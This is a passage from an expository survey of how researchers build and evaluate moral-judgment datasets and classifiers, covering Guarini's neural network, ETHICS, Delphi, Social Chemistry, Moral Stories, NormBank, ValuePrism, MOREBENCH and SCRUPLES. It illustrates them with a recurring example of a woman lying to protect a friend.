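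The network was trained on 59 cases and tested on 267. Some of the cases imitate an argument about abortion by the philosopher Judith Thomson. She imagines that you wake up connected to a violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. She argues that you may disconnect yourself, and that abortion after rape is permissible for similar reasons. Some opponents reply that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, while abortion kills. In line with this reply, Guarini labelled four training cases of killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, and four of allowing a death to escape one as permissible. The test set had 33 more cases of each type, and the network classified all the killings as impermissible and all the allowed deaths as permissible.

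After examining what the network had learned, Guarini concluded that it did not support Dancy, though it had seemed to because it generalised from a few examples without being given a moral principle. His conclusion depends on a distinction between total and contributory principles. If "lying is wrong" is a total principle, Mara did wrong by lying, whatever else is true of the case. If it is a contributory principle, lying counts against what she did, but loyalty to her friend may outweigh it. Guarini adopts the weaker version of the contributory idea, in which the principle fixes only whether a feature counts for or against an action, and how much it counts can vary from case to case.

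He therefore tested features separately. Every training case had included a motive or a consequence, but the network classified "Jill kills Jack" alone as impermissible. He then replaced the action with a meaningless code and kept the consequence, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and became free of an imposed burden. The network classified this case as permissible. Killing seemed to favour "impermissible" and freedom from a burden "permissible", with killing outweighing freedom from a burden when both were present.

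Guarini found further evidence in the values of the 24 hidden units, which place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. The first principal component, the direction in which the points varied most, separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocent people generally moved a case towards the impermissible side, and self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

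In one odd case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and as a result she avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, even though the case was closer to the permissible cases by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a cluster while allowing for the cluster's shape. Guarini's explanation is that the connections into the hidden units give more weight to freedom from the burden, while those to the output give more weight to killing. He thinks something similar may happen in people who oppose abortion after rape but find the violinist example unexpectedly persuasive.

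Guarini concludes that contributory principles help to describe what the network learned, even though nobody stated them and the network could not state them either. He also argues more generally that if killing had no standing tendency to count for or against an action, a verdict on one killing would give no guidance about the next. A learner would have to store each case separately and could not classify new ones. Dancy's own position is more moderate, since he allows that a feature can count in one direction by default and that the context can reverse it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can state the conditions under which a feature counts in its usual direction. Guarini's earlier paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) calls a principle "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for a person to use in reasoning. Guarini allows that a more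 complex network might have strong general tendencies with too many qualifications to list, in which case each side would be partly right.

The evidence against particularism is suggestive, but the network's design made contributory principles more likely to appear. Its units add up weighted inputs, so one would expect each feature to tend to push in one direction in a small network trained on a few dozen cases. The choice of distance measure also matters, and Guarini says he knows of no research on which measure best fits people's sense of moral similarity.

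Guarini's approach also falls partway between naming features and learning them. He chose the phrases, so the network had to learn how much weight to give "revenge" but not that revenge is relevant. In his example, "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" share no phrase, though a person can see that each violates somebody's autonomy. A network without autonomy among its inputs has no way to connect them. Guarini also decided the labels, so these experiments don't reduce the researcher's own moral choices.

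*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) gives some support to his main conclusion, using far more data. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on millions of choices from the Moral Machine website. Its input is the number of characters of each type on each side, and it correctly predicted 77% of choices in scenarios kept out of training. The researchers then used the network's preferences to work out a fixed score for each type of character, and added up the scores on each side. These sums agreed with the network's choices in 92% of scenarios, compared with 78% for always picking the more common answer, so fixed contributions describe most of the network's behaviour.

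Finding where the network stores these contributions was harder. Goel and colleagues identified 45 neurons that seemed to carry the information, but disabling them reduced the agreement by only about one percentage point. Some of the contributions are also unattractive. The presence of a pregnant woman made the network about 12 points more likely to favour a group, and the presence of a criminal made it about 10 points less likely. The network learned from people's choices to count criminals for less, although nobody had chosen that as a principle.

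### ETHICS, and what workers wrote for it

The networks of the 2020s could start from ordinary sentences, and the ETHICS dataset tested how much moral knowledge they had already learned from text. Hendrycks and colleagues say the dataset is large enough to measure that knowledge but too small to teach it to a network.

The dataset has five parts, and workers wrote different material for each:

- **Justice.** A worker describes how someone usually treats another person, then writes two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for a change. A volunteer at a homeless shelter stops giving Jenny extra food because she has found a job, or because she is pregnant. Other items ask whether someone deserves something for the reason given.
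- **Virtue ethics.** A worker picks two character traits and writes a scenario for each, changing only a few words. A woman who gets too much change returns it in one version and knowingly leaves with it in the other. The model has to say whether a given trait, such as "honest", fits the scenario.
- **Deontology.** Workers write a request with possible excuses, or a role with possible duties. If someone asks you to walk the dog, it is a reasonable excuse that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk theirs.
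- **Utilitarianism.** This is the part on well-being, with its rankings of scenarios by pleasantness.
- **Commonsense morality.** This is the everyday-morality part, in which the model predicts whether the narrator did something clearly wrong.

The format affects which moral judgment the labels record. In the deontology part, Mara's case would become the request "Could you tell my boss I was ill?" and the excuse "But that would be a lie." Most people would probably accept the excuse, but it wouldn't follow that Mara did wrong by agreeing, which is the question in the commonsense part.

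For justice, deontology and commonsense morality, five workers relabelled each example, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it if at least four agreed. For virtue ethics, they required all three workers to agree on a trait. For utilitarianism, seven workers checked each ranking, and a majority had to agree with every comparison between adjacent items. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples with the same five parts, also excludes examples that divided its annotators.

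The ETHICS researchers selected the harder test set by training two small language models, compact versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on 80% of the examples and testing them on the other 20%. They did this five times with different splits, then put the examples with the largest average errors into the hard set.

The best model on average was ALBERT-xxlarge, from the same family as BERT. All figures are percentages.

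| Part | Examples | Guessing | ALBERT, ordinary test | ALBERT, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 26,500 | 6.3 | 59.9 | 38.2 |
| Virtue ethics | 38,000 | 8.2 | 64.1 | 37.8 |
| Deontology | 25,300 | 6.3 | 64.1 | 37.2 |
| Utilitarianism | 22,800 pairs | 50.0 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Commonsense morality | 21,800 | 50.0 | 85.1 | 59.0 |

The low scores in the first three rows are partly due to strict marking. A model gets credit only if it labels every example in a related group correctly. For deontology, guessing gives 6.3%, or one in 16, which is the chance of guessing four yes-or-no answers correctly. If ALBERT's errors were independent, its group score of 64.1% would mean it got about 89% of the single questions right. The strict marking is still useful because a model that accepts every excuse gets half of the single questions right but no complete groups.

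GPT-3, a much larger model, was given only a few dozen examples instead of being trained on the dataset. It averaged 39.3% on the ordinary tests, against ALBERT's 71.0%. On the hard commonsense set, however, it scored 66.0%, higher than any model trained for the task. One likely reason is that the hard examples were selected using models related to BERT and RoBERTa, so they were difficult for models of that kind.

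Individual errors show that some of the learned features were not moral ones. BERT-base, a smaller model, classified setting a shivering baby on the burning logs of a fireplace as acceptable. It also gave a 55% probability that advising a woman to undergo sterilisation "to improve the gene pool" was clearly wrong when her name was Lauren, but 46% when it was Ruth. No ethicist would have listed the name as a feature. Hendrycks and colleagues could not explain this behaviour, whereas anyone could have traced such an error in GenEth to the clause responsible.

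The models were also poor at recognising contentious cases. The researchers collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which voters had split roughly evenly and checked whether the models were less certain about them than about clear cases. The best model, RoBERTa-large, was less certain about a randomly chosen contentious post than about a randomly chosen clear one 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models had trained only on scenarios with broad agreement, so they had little opportunity to learn what makes a case contentious.

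ETHICS still depends a good deal on the researchers' judgment. Workers supplied the scenarios and labels, but the researchers divided morality into five parts, mostly by philosophical theory, and told the workers what to write for each. They also left out divisive topics such as mercy killing. These decisions are defensible, but they are about as value-laden as an ethicist's choice of duties for a driving system.

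### Building Delphi

The Delphi project aimed to teach machines moral judgment as well as test it. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented an early version, and a public demonstration received more than four million queries. The approach follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases.

The team assembled its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from four existing datasets:

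| Source | Material | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | everyday situations | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | short narratives with context | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | statements involving social bias | 28,000 |
| ETHICS, commonsense part | clear-cut moral situations | 21,000 |

Together, the sources provide 1.7 million judgments, nearly nine-tenths of them from Social Chemistry. The sources had different formats, so the researchers used templates to turn each judgment into a query and an answer. A query can be a statement, a description of a situation or a question. The answer is either yes or no with a short restatement, or a free phrase such as "it is rude". For a query about driving a friend to the airport without bringing your licence, Delphi's answer is that it is irresponsible, while for the question of whether you can drive your friend there in the morning, the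 answer is that this is considerate.

Jiang and colleagues built their system by training an existing language model, UNICORN, on the Norm Bank. Earlier researchers had made UNICORN by taking T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and training it further on questions about everyday common sense. Jiang and colleagues wanted a model with this training because many moral judgments depend on physical facts. For example, seeing why it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that the child could get a shock.

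Delphi's judgments matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of held-out examples. These came from the same four datasets as the training examples, so the figure measures agreement on familiar kinds of situations. It also measures agreement with a particular group of mostly educated white Americans.

In a further experiment, the model reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the training examples, at most about 1,700 judgments, and 93.2% with all of them. A thousand times more data roughly halved the error rate, from 13.1% to 6.8%. This suggests that most of the relevant knowledge was in the language model before it was trained on any moral labels, and that a small number of labels were enough to bring it out. It could also mean that most Norm Bank examples are easy, and both explanations may be true.

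The other experiment compared simple situations, such as "speaking", with compound ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". A model trained only on simple situations reached 87.1%, while one trained on a mixture of simple and compound situations reached 89.7% with a seventh as much data. This supports the argument about context. To learn when speaking is rude, a network must be trained on examples in which the circumstances change the verdict, and more examples of bare actions are a poor substitute.

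In 2021, the team compared Delphi with GPT-3, which matched the labels 60.2% of the time, or 82.8% when its prompt included examples. The later paper added GPT-3.5 at 79.4% and GPT-4 at 79.5%, both without examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general training is not enough for language models to fully predict human moral judgment, and that AI systems need to be taught morality explicitly.

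That conclusion now looks too strong. Delphi had learned from 1.7 million judgments in the same style as the test, including where its annotators drew the line between "it's okay" and "it's good", while the general models had not been trained on these conventions. GPT-3 gained 22 points from a few examples, which suggests that much of the gap came from the conventions. The strongest general models that Machidon and colleagues tested on ETHICS items in 2026 did about as well as human annotators without special training. The items were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Delphi's, but they do show that a model no longer needs a large collection of moral labels to reproduce people's verdicts on clear everyday cases.

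Delphi also shows that researchers still have to make some choices when a classifier learns from examples. The Norm Bank doesn't separate morality from etiquette, because its creators accept an argument from psychology that there is no coherent distinction between them, so Delphi can judge throwing a meatball to be rude in the same way that it judges killing a bear to be wrong. Machidon and colleagues mostly excluded etiquette. Each team decided what morality covers, and a classifier trained on its data would learn that decision. Still, a few such decisions leave more to the annotators than a full set of rules would, so the argument from the researcher's own values still holds in a weaker form.

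### A moral direction in text embeddings

A language model that can learn to predict moral verdicts from 1,700 examples may not need any examples. In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) argued that ordinary text already records what people approve of, and that a simple calculation can recover it.

They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. To assess an action, they put it into a question such as "Should I murder people?" and compare the question with two possible answers, "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". If q is the embedding of the question, and a and b are those of the two answers, the score is

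bias = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. A positive score means that the question is closer to "yes". Suppose the question about Mara's lie had a similarity of 0.62 to "yes" and 0.65 to "no". The score would be −0.03, a slight tendency towards "don't". Because the wording matters ("Is it okay to" and "Is it recommended to" can give different results), Schramowski and colleagues average the scores from ten pairs of questions and answers.

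The algebra of the score explains why people speak of a moral "direction". If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the cosine of a and q is their dot product a·q, so the score equals (a − b)·q. The difference a − b points from "no" to "yes", and the score measures how far the question lies in that direction. The same group later looked for a single such direction across many actions using principal components, which Guarini had applied to his hidden units.

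The method distinguishes actions that share a verb, giving "killing time" a positive score and "killing people" a negative one. Schramowski and colleagues also retrained the encoder on different collections of text, including books and news from 1510 to 2008–2009, religious texts and the constitutions of 193 countries, and found that the scores changed with the source. This is good evidence that the scores come from the text and are not an accident of the method. It also confirms that the scores are descriptive, since an encoder trained on old books reproduces the attitudes in those books.

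It is less clear that the attitudes are moral. "Should I?" is also a question about prudence, and one of the paper's own examples of what one shouldn't do is eat dirt, which is unwise but hardly immoral. The researchers checked the scores against another measure, based on how closely each verb is associated with lists of positive and negative words, and found a strong correlation. But those lists came from psychological tests of general liking and disliking, so the correlation would also be high if both methods mainly measured whether an action sounds pleasant.

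A single direction has another limitation, which matters more for dilemmas. Mara's lie is disloyal to nobody but dishonest to her friend's employer. On a scale from "don't" to "do", these considerations may cancel out and leave a score near zero, about the same score an action of no moral interest would get. To distinguish a dilemma from such an action, a classifier needs a separate direction for each concern.

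In *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024), Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah tried to build an embedding space in which different moral concerns occupy different regions. They used contrastive learning, which moves the embeddings of related sentences closer together and those of unrelated sentences further apart. They found that such a space is possible but hard to learn from unlabelled text alone, and that the network needed human labels to separate the concerns. Approval and disapproval seem to be prominent enough in ordinary writing for a network to learn them without labels, but it still needs people to label examples before it can distinguish loyalty from honesty.

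## The view that annotators should mark norms, intentions, consequences and reasons

Three annotators may call Mara's lie wrong for different reasons. One may object to deceiving an employer, another may think the friend should have made his own excuses, and the third may expect the employer to find out. The label "wrong" doesn't record these reasons, so a network trained on such labels may learn to base its predictions on something irrelevant, such as a person's name.

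Many researchers therefore ask annotators for enrichment, which is any information beyond the label that adds meaning to a scenario, such as the norm at stake, the person's intention or the consequence of the act. GenEth also records what a verdict depends on, but as numbers on a short list of duties, whereas enrichment is mostly ordinary text. An annotator who thinks a broken promise is what matters most in a case can write that down even if the designers never thought of promises, and the model can learn from it. However, the extra text takes more work to collect, and it can reveal the label to the model.

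### Rules of thumb

Delphi took most of its training data from one such project, *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), which collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, a set of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Crowd workers wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation, 292,000 in all. Each rule joins a judgment to an action, as in "It is bad to betray a friend", and has to make sense without the situation that prompted it. The instructions were to write the kind of rule one might teach a five-year-old. Rules had to be general, such as a rule against selfishness rather than one about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother.

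Rules of thumb can conflict, and they can apply to different people. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the paper gives four rules: it is wrong to injure people, to steal and to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. The rules on injury and revenge apply to the narrator, and those on stealing and betrayal apply to the thief. A single verdict on the punch would not record the rules, the conflict between them or whom each applies to.

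Workers then broke each rule down into 12 attributes. Some belong to the rule, such as who should follow it, how many people would agree with it and which moral foundation it draws on. Others belong to the action inside the rule, including whether it is good or bad, whether it is legal and how much cultural pressure people feel to do it or avoid it. Mara's case might produce two rules, marked as follows:

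| Attribute | "It is wrong to lie to an employer" | "You should help a friend who asks" |
|---|---|---|
| Who should follow it | Mara | Mara |
| Moral foundation | fairness | loyalty |
| Expected agreement | most people | most people |
| Judgment of the action | bad | good |
| Cultural pressure | against | for |
| Legality | legal | legal |

Unlike a majority label, the table shows why Mara's case is hard. It also shows two limits of the scheme. Moral foundations theory has no separate category for honesty, so the annotator has to use fairness instead. The scheme also has no attribute that records which rule should take priority. Forbes and colleagues set out to describe norms rather than settle conflicts between them, but a classifier that must return one verdict needs another source for that information.

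Separating moral judgment from cultural pressure seems useful. Forbes and colleagues found that people consider some actions morally good or bad but feel free to do them or not, and consider others morally neutral but feel strong pressure to do or avoid them. A dataset with only a "wrong" label would tend to mix the two.

The researchers also trained language models to write a rule for a new situation that fitted a given set of attributes. People rated the rules' relevance from 1 to 3. The best model, T5, averaged 2.8, against 1.2 for rules picked at random. Matching the attributes was harder. GPT-2 XL, the most consistent model, scored 0.51 out of 1 for matching the requested moral judgment and 0.42 for cultural pressure, against 0.27 and 0.21 for random rules. For legality, GPT-2 XL and the random rules both scored 0.74, and for moral foundations the model scored 0.79 against 0.75. Random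 rules probably did well on these two attributes because the same few values fit most rules, so high scores on them are weak evidence of what the model learned.

### What each added field contributes

Social Chemistry attaches many rules to one short situation. Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, instead had workers build a whole story around one rule. Each worker chose a norm from three that the researchers had taken from Social Chemistry, and wrote six more sentences. A story about Mara might go like this:

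- **Norm:** It is wrong to lie to an employer.
- **Situation:** Mara's friend missed work for a job interview, and his boss asks her where he was.
- **Intention:** Mara wants to protect her friend's job.
- **Moral action:** Mara says that he should ask her friend.
- **Moral consequence:** The friend explains and gets off with a warning.
- **Immoral action:** Mara says that her friend was ill.
- **Immoral consequence:** The boss learns the truth and stops trusting both of them.

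Both actions had to be reasonable ways of achieving the intention, so that the important difference between them was whether they followed the norm. Workers also had to describe the actions without morally loaded words such as "steal", because a model could use them as a shortcut. The researchers kept 12,000 of about 14,000 stories.

The choice of norm largely determines which action is labelled moral. Had the worker chosen "You should help a friend who asks", telling the boss that he was ill could have been the moral action and refusing to answer the immoral one. Because each story has only one norm, a dilemma is reduced to whether somebody followed a rule. Emelin and colleagues also left out controversial norms, so the dataset, like ETHICS, mainly contains cases on which they expected people to agree.

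To find out what each field contributes, the researchers trained RoBERTa-large to say whether an action was moral, first from the action alone and then with more of the story. They made the test harder than usual by dividing the stories in three different ways:

- **Norm distance.** The test stories use the norms least similar to those in training.
- **Lexical bias.** The test stories contain the fewest words that are typical of moral or immoral actions.
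- **Minimal pairs.** The test stories are those in which the two actions have the most similar wording.

The table gives the accuracy on each test set, in per cent.

| What the model receives | Norm distance | Lexical bias | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action alone | 84 | 79 | 80 |
| Action and norm | 92 | 88 | 87 |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| All of these and the consequence | 99 | 99 | 99 |

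Adding the norm halves the error rate on unfamiliar norms, from 16% to 8%. This is strong evidence that the model can compare an action with a written rule, even one unlike the rules it trained on. The situation and the intention add only one point in that column but three or four in the others, so they seem to help most when the wording of the action is a weaker clue to its label.

The rise to 99% is much less impressive, because workers tended to write happy endings for moral actions and unhappy ones for immoral actions, so the model could get the answer from the ending alone. Emelin and colleagues found that accuracy stayed at 98–99% when they gave the model only the action and its consequence, without the norm or any context. In one story, a man lets his dog off the leash, and the dog jumps on a pedestrian who threatens to call animal control. The bad ending shows that this is the immoral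 version of the story, whatever the reader thinks about leashes.

A model that relies on endings would judge Mara's lie poorly. The lie might well work, with the boss wishing her friend a quick recovery, and the model would then probably call it moral. Someone who wants advice before acting also doesn't know the consequence yet. The 90–93% figures are therefore a better guide to what enrichment adds, though they depend on someone having already picked out the right norm. Researchers have since used Moral Stories to build contrast sets, which are test examples made by small edits, to probe more directly what a classifier responds to.

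The separate fields also let researchers check a model's suggestions one requirement at a time. Emelin and colleagues asked a model to write an action that served a given intention and followed or broke a given norm. One attempt for the dog owner, who wants to tire out his collie and is supposed to keep it on a leash, described a long, exhausting walk but didn't mention the leash. Human evaluators found that 66% of the model's actions addressed the norm. This rose to 83% when the researchers ranked several candidate actions by how well they met the requirements, and to 89% with a method that also anticipated the consequences.

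### Judging before and after reading the consequences

Consequences are less revealing when both options turn out badly. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) collected human verdicts on 100 everyday dilemmas for *Moral Safety in LLMs*, a study of bias in language models. Three annotators chose between two options after reading only the dilemma, then chose again after reading a negative consequence of each option. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague who is a close friend bullying students. If the teacher stays silent, the bullying gets worse and the teacher loses the job. If the teacher reports it, the friendship ends. The majority chose to report the bullying both before and after reading these consequences.

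The annotators agreed only slightly more after reading the consequences. Their Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.36, a difference that could easily be chance with three people and 100 dilemmas. The same annotators had a kappa of 0.92 on which option was better for one particular person in the story, such as the bullying colleague. They evidently understood the situations and what was at stake, but still disagreed about what to do.

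The choices of one language model, OLMo 3 7B, matched the annotators' first majority verdict on 70 of 99 dilemmas but their second on only 62, so the majority must have switched on at least eight dilemmas, and possibly on many more. A fresh group of annotators in the second round might have produced more changes, since people who have just committed themselves to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

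This is a useful contrast with Moral Stories for dataset designers. A consequence that follows from only one of the two options nearly determines the label, but when both options have bad consequences, annotators still have to weigh them against each other, however detailed the scenario is.

### Recording the conditions under which a verdict changes

Annotators can also start from the behaviour and supply the circumstances. For *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave annotators a setting and a behaviour, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asked when that behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient who is checking in. Annotators built these conditions, called constraints, from menus covering people's roles and attributes, their other behaviours and the environment. They could also add their own,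 and they joined constraints with AND and OR. NormBank contains 155,000 norms, with an average of 2.6 constraints each.

Ziems and colleagues wanted to capture non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. It is usually okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. Nobody could work out the third verdict just by reading the first two. For Mara's case, the setting might be an office and the behaviour "say that a colleague is ill":

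- **Expected** if the colleague's condition is "ill" AND the boss's behaviour is "asking about the absence".
- **Okay** if PERSON's role is "friend" AND the colleague's behaviour is "attending a job interview" AND the boss's characteristic is "vindictive".
- **Unexpected** if PERSON's role is "manager" AND the colleague's behaviour is "attending a job interview".

This format makes the annotator state what the original two-sentence scenario did not specify, such as how the boss treats people who look for other jobs.

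The three labels are less well suited to moral questions. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people are very likely to do, so it can't separate the two when an act is common but wrong, as covering for a friend may be. Ziems and colleagues say that NormBank describes social life and that nobody should use it for moral advice.

Conditions are also hard to check. When other people evaluated a sample of the human-written situations, a majority rated only 55% of them correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. One annotator wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, and another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to predict the label from the conditions, and it was right 75% of the time for combinations of setting and behaviour it had not seen.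 That accuracy is decent, but it measures agreement with annotations that other people often disputed.

To test whether this knowledge is useful elsewhere, the researchers trained a model on NormBank before training it to make forced choices between two actions. Its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 71.1%. But training it first on Social IQa instead, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions, gave 70.9%. Most of the gain may therefore come from general knowledge of social life rather than from the conditions that make NormBank distinctive.

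### Enrichment written by models and checked by people

Writing norms, consequences and conditions is slow work, and language models can do it cheaply. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on each of 31,000 situations that people had typed into the Delphi demonstration. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries, each with an explanation and a label for whether the consideration supports the action, opposes it or could do either. One of the paper's examples, telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, is close to Mara's case. Honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.

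Three crowd workers checked each item in a 10% sample, and all three approved 91% of the considerations and 87% of the judgments about whether they counted for or against an action. When asked to add anything missing, workers did so only 0.35% of the time. That low rate is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems, because approving a sensible list is easier than noticing what it leaves out.

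Sorensen and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on the data. For each consideration v, it estimates a relevance R and a direction V, which is positive for support and negative for opposition. The researchers combine these into a verdict on an action a:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Suppose Kaleido gave honesty a hypothetical relevance of 0.9 and a direction of −1, loyalty 0.8 and +1, and the friend's livelihood 0.6 and +0.5. The total would be −0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.2, slightly in favour of Mara's lie. A user who thinks livelihood shouldn't count can set its weight to zero, which changes the total to −0.1, slightly against it.

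The calculation is easy to inspect, but it treats relevance as importance. Honesty is relevant to both a white lie and perjury, so its relevance score could be near 1 for both, although it matters far more for perjury. Kaleido also learned relevance by distinguishing the considerations GPT-4 had listed for a situation from those it had listed for other situations. Its scores correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who thought a consideration relevant.

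Even so, this simple sum gave the right verdict for 75% of the test actions from Moral Stories and 78% of those from ETHICS, where always giving the more common answer would score about 50%. Delphi, which had been trained on both datasets, scored about 86% on each. Kaleido's output was also more uncertain for scenarios that other researchers had classed as ambiguous, though nobody had trained it to recognise them. This suggests that conflicting considerations are a useful sign that a case is hard.

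Newer models can fill in more specific fields. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) used a language model to annotate 135 dilemmas from Reddit, rating how serious each one was and recording who was affected, and validated the annotations against human labels. The study ran each annotation three times and averaged the seriousness ratings. The model received the posts but not the verdicts, which is a sensible precaution because a model given the verdicts may rate condemned acts as more serious. The Moral Compass annotations were not kept separate from verdicts in this way.

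### Grading actions instead of sorting them

Annotators can also give a more detailed verdict. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked them to rate actions from 1 (very unacceptable) to 5 (very acceptable). The dataset has more than 20,000 short scenarios, each set in a computer-generated picture that several scenarios usually share. In one domestic scene, Mark either lets Catherine leave and makes his own dinner, which scores 5, or forces her to stay and make it for him, which scores 2. Annotators also marked whether their rating rested mainly on the text, the picture or both.

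With several actions for one picture, a model can learn their order. Suppose that annotators gave 4 to Mara refusing to answer, 2 to her saying that her friend was ill, and 1 to her forging a doctor's note. If the model's scores for these actions are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability it assigns to the correct order is

P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + e^s₃)

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the best action from all three, and the second is the probability of choosing the better of the remaining two. Training reduces −log P, which extends the method ETHICS used for pairs. A yes-or-no label with a cut-off of 2.5 would mark both the lie and the forgery as unacceptable, so training on it would not push the model to score them differently.

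Park and colleagues compared the methods on the same data. Rankings from models trained on whole lists had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.68 with the annotators' rankings (identical orders score 1), compared with 0.60 for models trained on pairs and 0.55 for models trained on yes-or-no labels. The result shows that the finer ratings contain information a model can learn, although it is not surprising that models trained to rank are better at ranking.

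The claim about pictures is less well supported. Park and colleagues report that 68% of human judgments changed once people saw the picture. However, they compared the new judgments with older labels from Delphi's Norm Bank, which different people had given on a different scale. A breakdown by what annotators said they had relied on gives a higher overall figure. Ratings differed from the old label in 82% of cases where annotators relied on the picture, and also in 82% of cases where they relied on the text alone. If the pictures were the main cause, the figure for text alone should be much lower.

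### Scoring the reasons without a verdict

The most extensive enrichment dispenses with the verdict. *MOREBENCH* (2025) is a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios, some about people seeking advice and others about AI systems that have to act on their own. For each scenario, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria. Each has a weight p from −3, for something critically detrimental, to +3, for something critically important. The score is

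s = Σ r·|p| / Σ |p|

where r is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and −1 otherwise. For Mara, an expert might write "recognises that the employer would be deceived" (+3), "considers asking the friend to explain himself" (+2) and "suggests forging a doctor's note" (−3). A response that mentions the deception, overlooks the friend and doesn't suggest forgery would score (3 − 2 + 3) / 8 = 0.5.

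A language model decides whether a response meets each criterion. Two human experts who did the same job agreed with a kappa of 0.75, far above the 0.36 in the study by Shafiei and colleagues. The tasks differ, but the gap makes sense because it is easier to agree on whether somebody has considered the employer than on whether Mara should lie.

The models tested in 2025, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on logical process, which cover how a response weighs competing considerations. Scores had almost no correlation with results on mathematics and coding tests. They varied between models partly because a longer chain of reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, and the researchers also report length-corrected scores. A response that lists many considerations can still earn credit for many of them with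 little reasoning about how they fit together.

This method requires philosophers to write 23 criteria per scenario, which makes it far too expensive for a training set the size of Social Chemistry. But it lets researchers assess a response to a real dilemma without first deciding the answer. To check this, the researchers had experts write high-quality arguments for one conclusion in each of 30 cases, and had other experts write equally good arguments for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. Two people who disagree about Mara's lie could therefore both score well, as long as each dealt with the considerations that the experts had listed.

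## The view that disagreement between annotators should be kept

Suppose ten people judge Mara's lie, and six call it wrong while four call it acceptable. The majority label is "wrong", but many researchers think this label misrepresents the result. The four may have read the scenario as carefully as the six and put more weight on loyalty. In that case, the accurate report is that people are divided.

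Moral questions differ from many labelling tasks in that people can agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts, as the annotators did in the study by Shafiei and colleagues. If four people in ten label a photograph of a dog as a cat, by contrast, they have made a mistake, and outvoting them does no harm.

Opponents reply that some annotators are tired, careless or confused, and that a classifier trained on their mistakes will be worse. Both sides accept that annotations contain errors as well as real disagreement, but they differ over which is more common and what to do when nobody can tell them apart.

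### Scruples and training on the whole vote

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) is the best-known dataset of divided verdicts. Like *ETHICS*, it uses posts from a Reddit forum where people vote on who was in the wrong, but it also keeps the posts that divided voters, along with the number of votes for each verdict. It has 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 votes, with a median of eight votes per anecdote.

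Voters blamed the other person in 54.4% of votes, the author in 29.8%, nobody in 8.9% and everybody in 4.8%. In the remaining 2.1%, they asked for more information. In one anecdote, the author shuts the door on an insurance salesperson before the salesperson can speak. A friend thinks this was rude, but all seven voters blamed the salesperson. Voters hear only the author's side, which may be one reason they so often blame the other person. They can also read each other's comments, so their votes are less independent than those of annotators who work alone.

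To train a model on a divided vote, researchers compare its predicted probabilities with the shares of the vote. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ pⱼ log qⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of people who gave verdict j and qⱼ is the probability that the model assigns to it. For Mara's lie, the shares are 0.6 for "wrong" and 0.4 for "acceptable". The table compares the loss on this vote with the loss on the majority label, which treats the shares as 1 and 0.

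| Model's probability of "wrong" | Loss on the 6–4 vote | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

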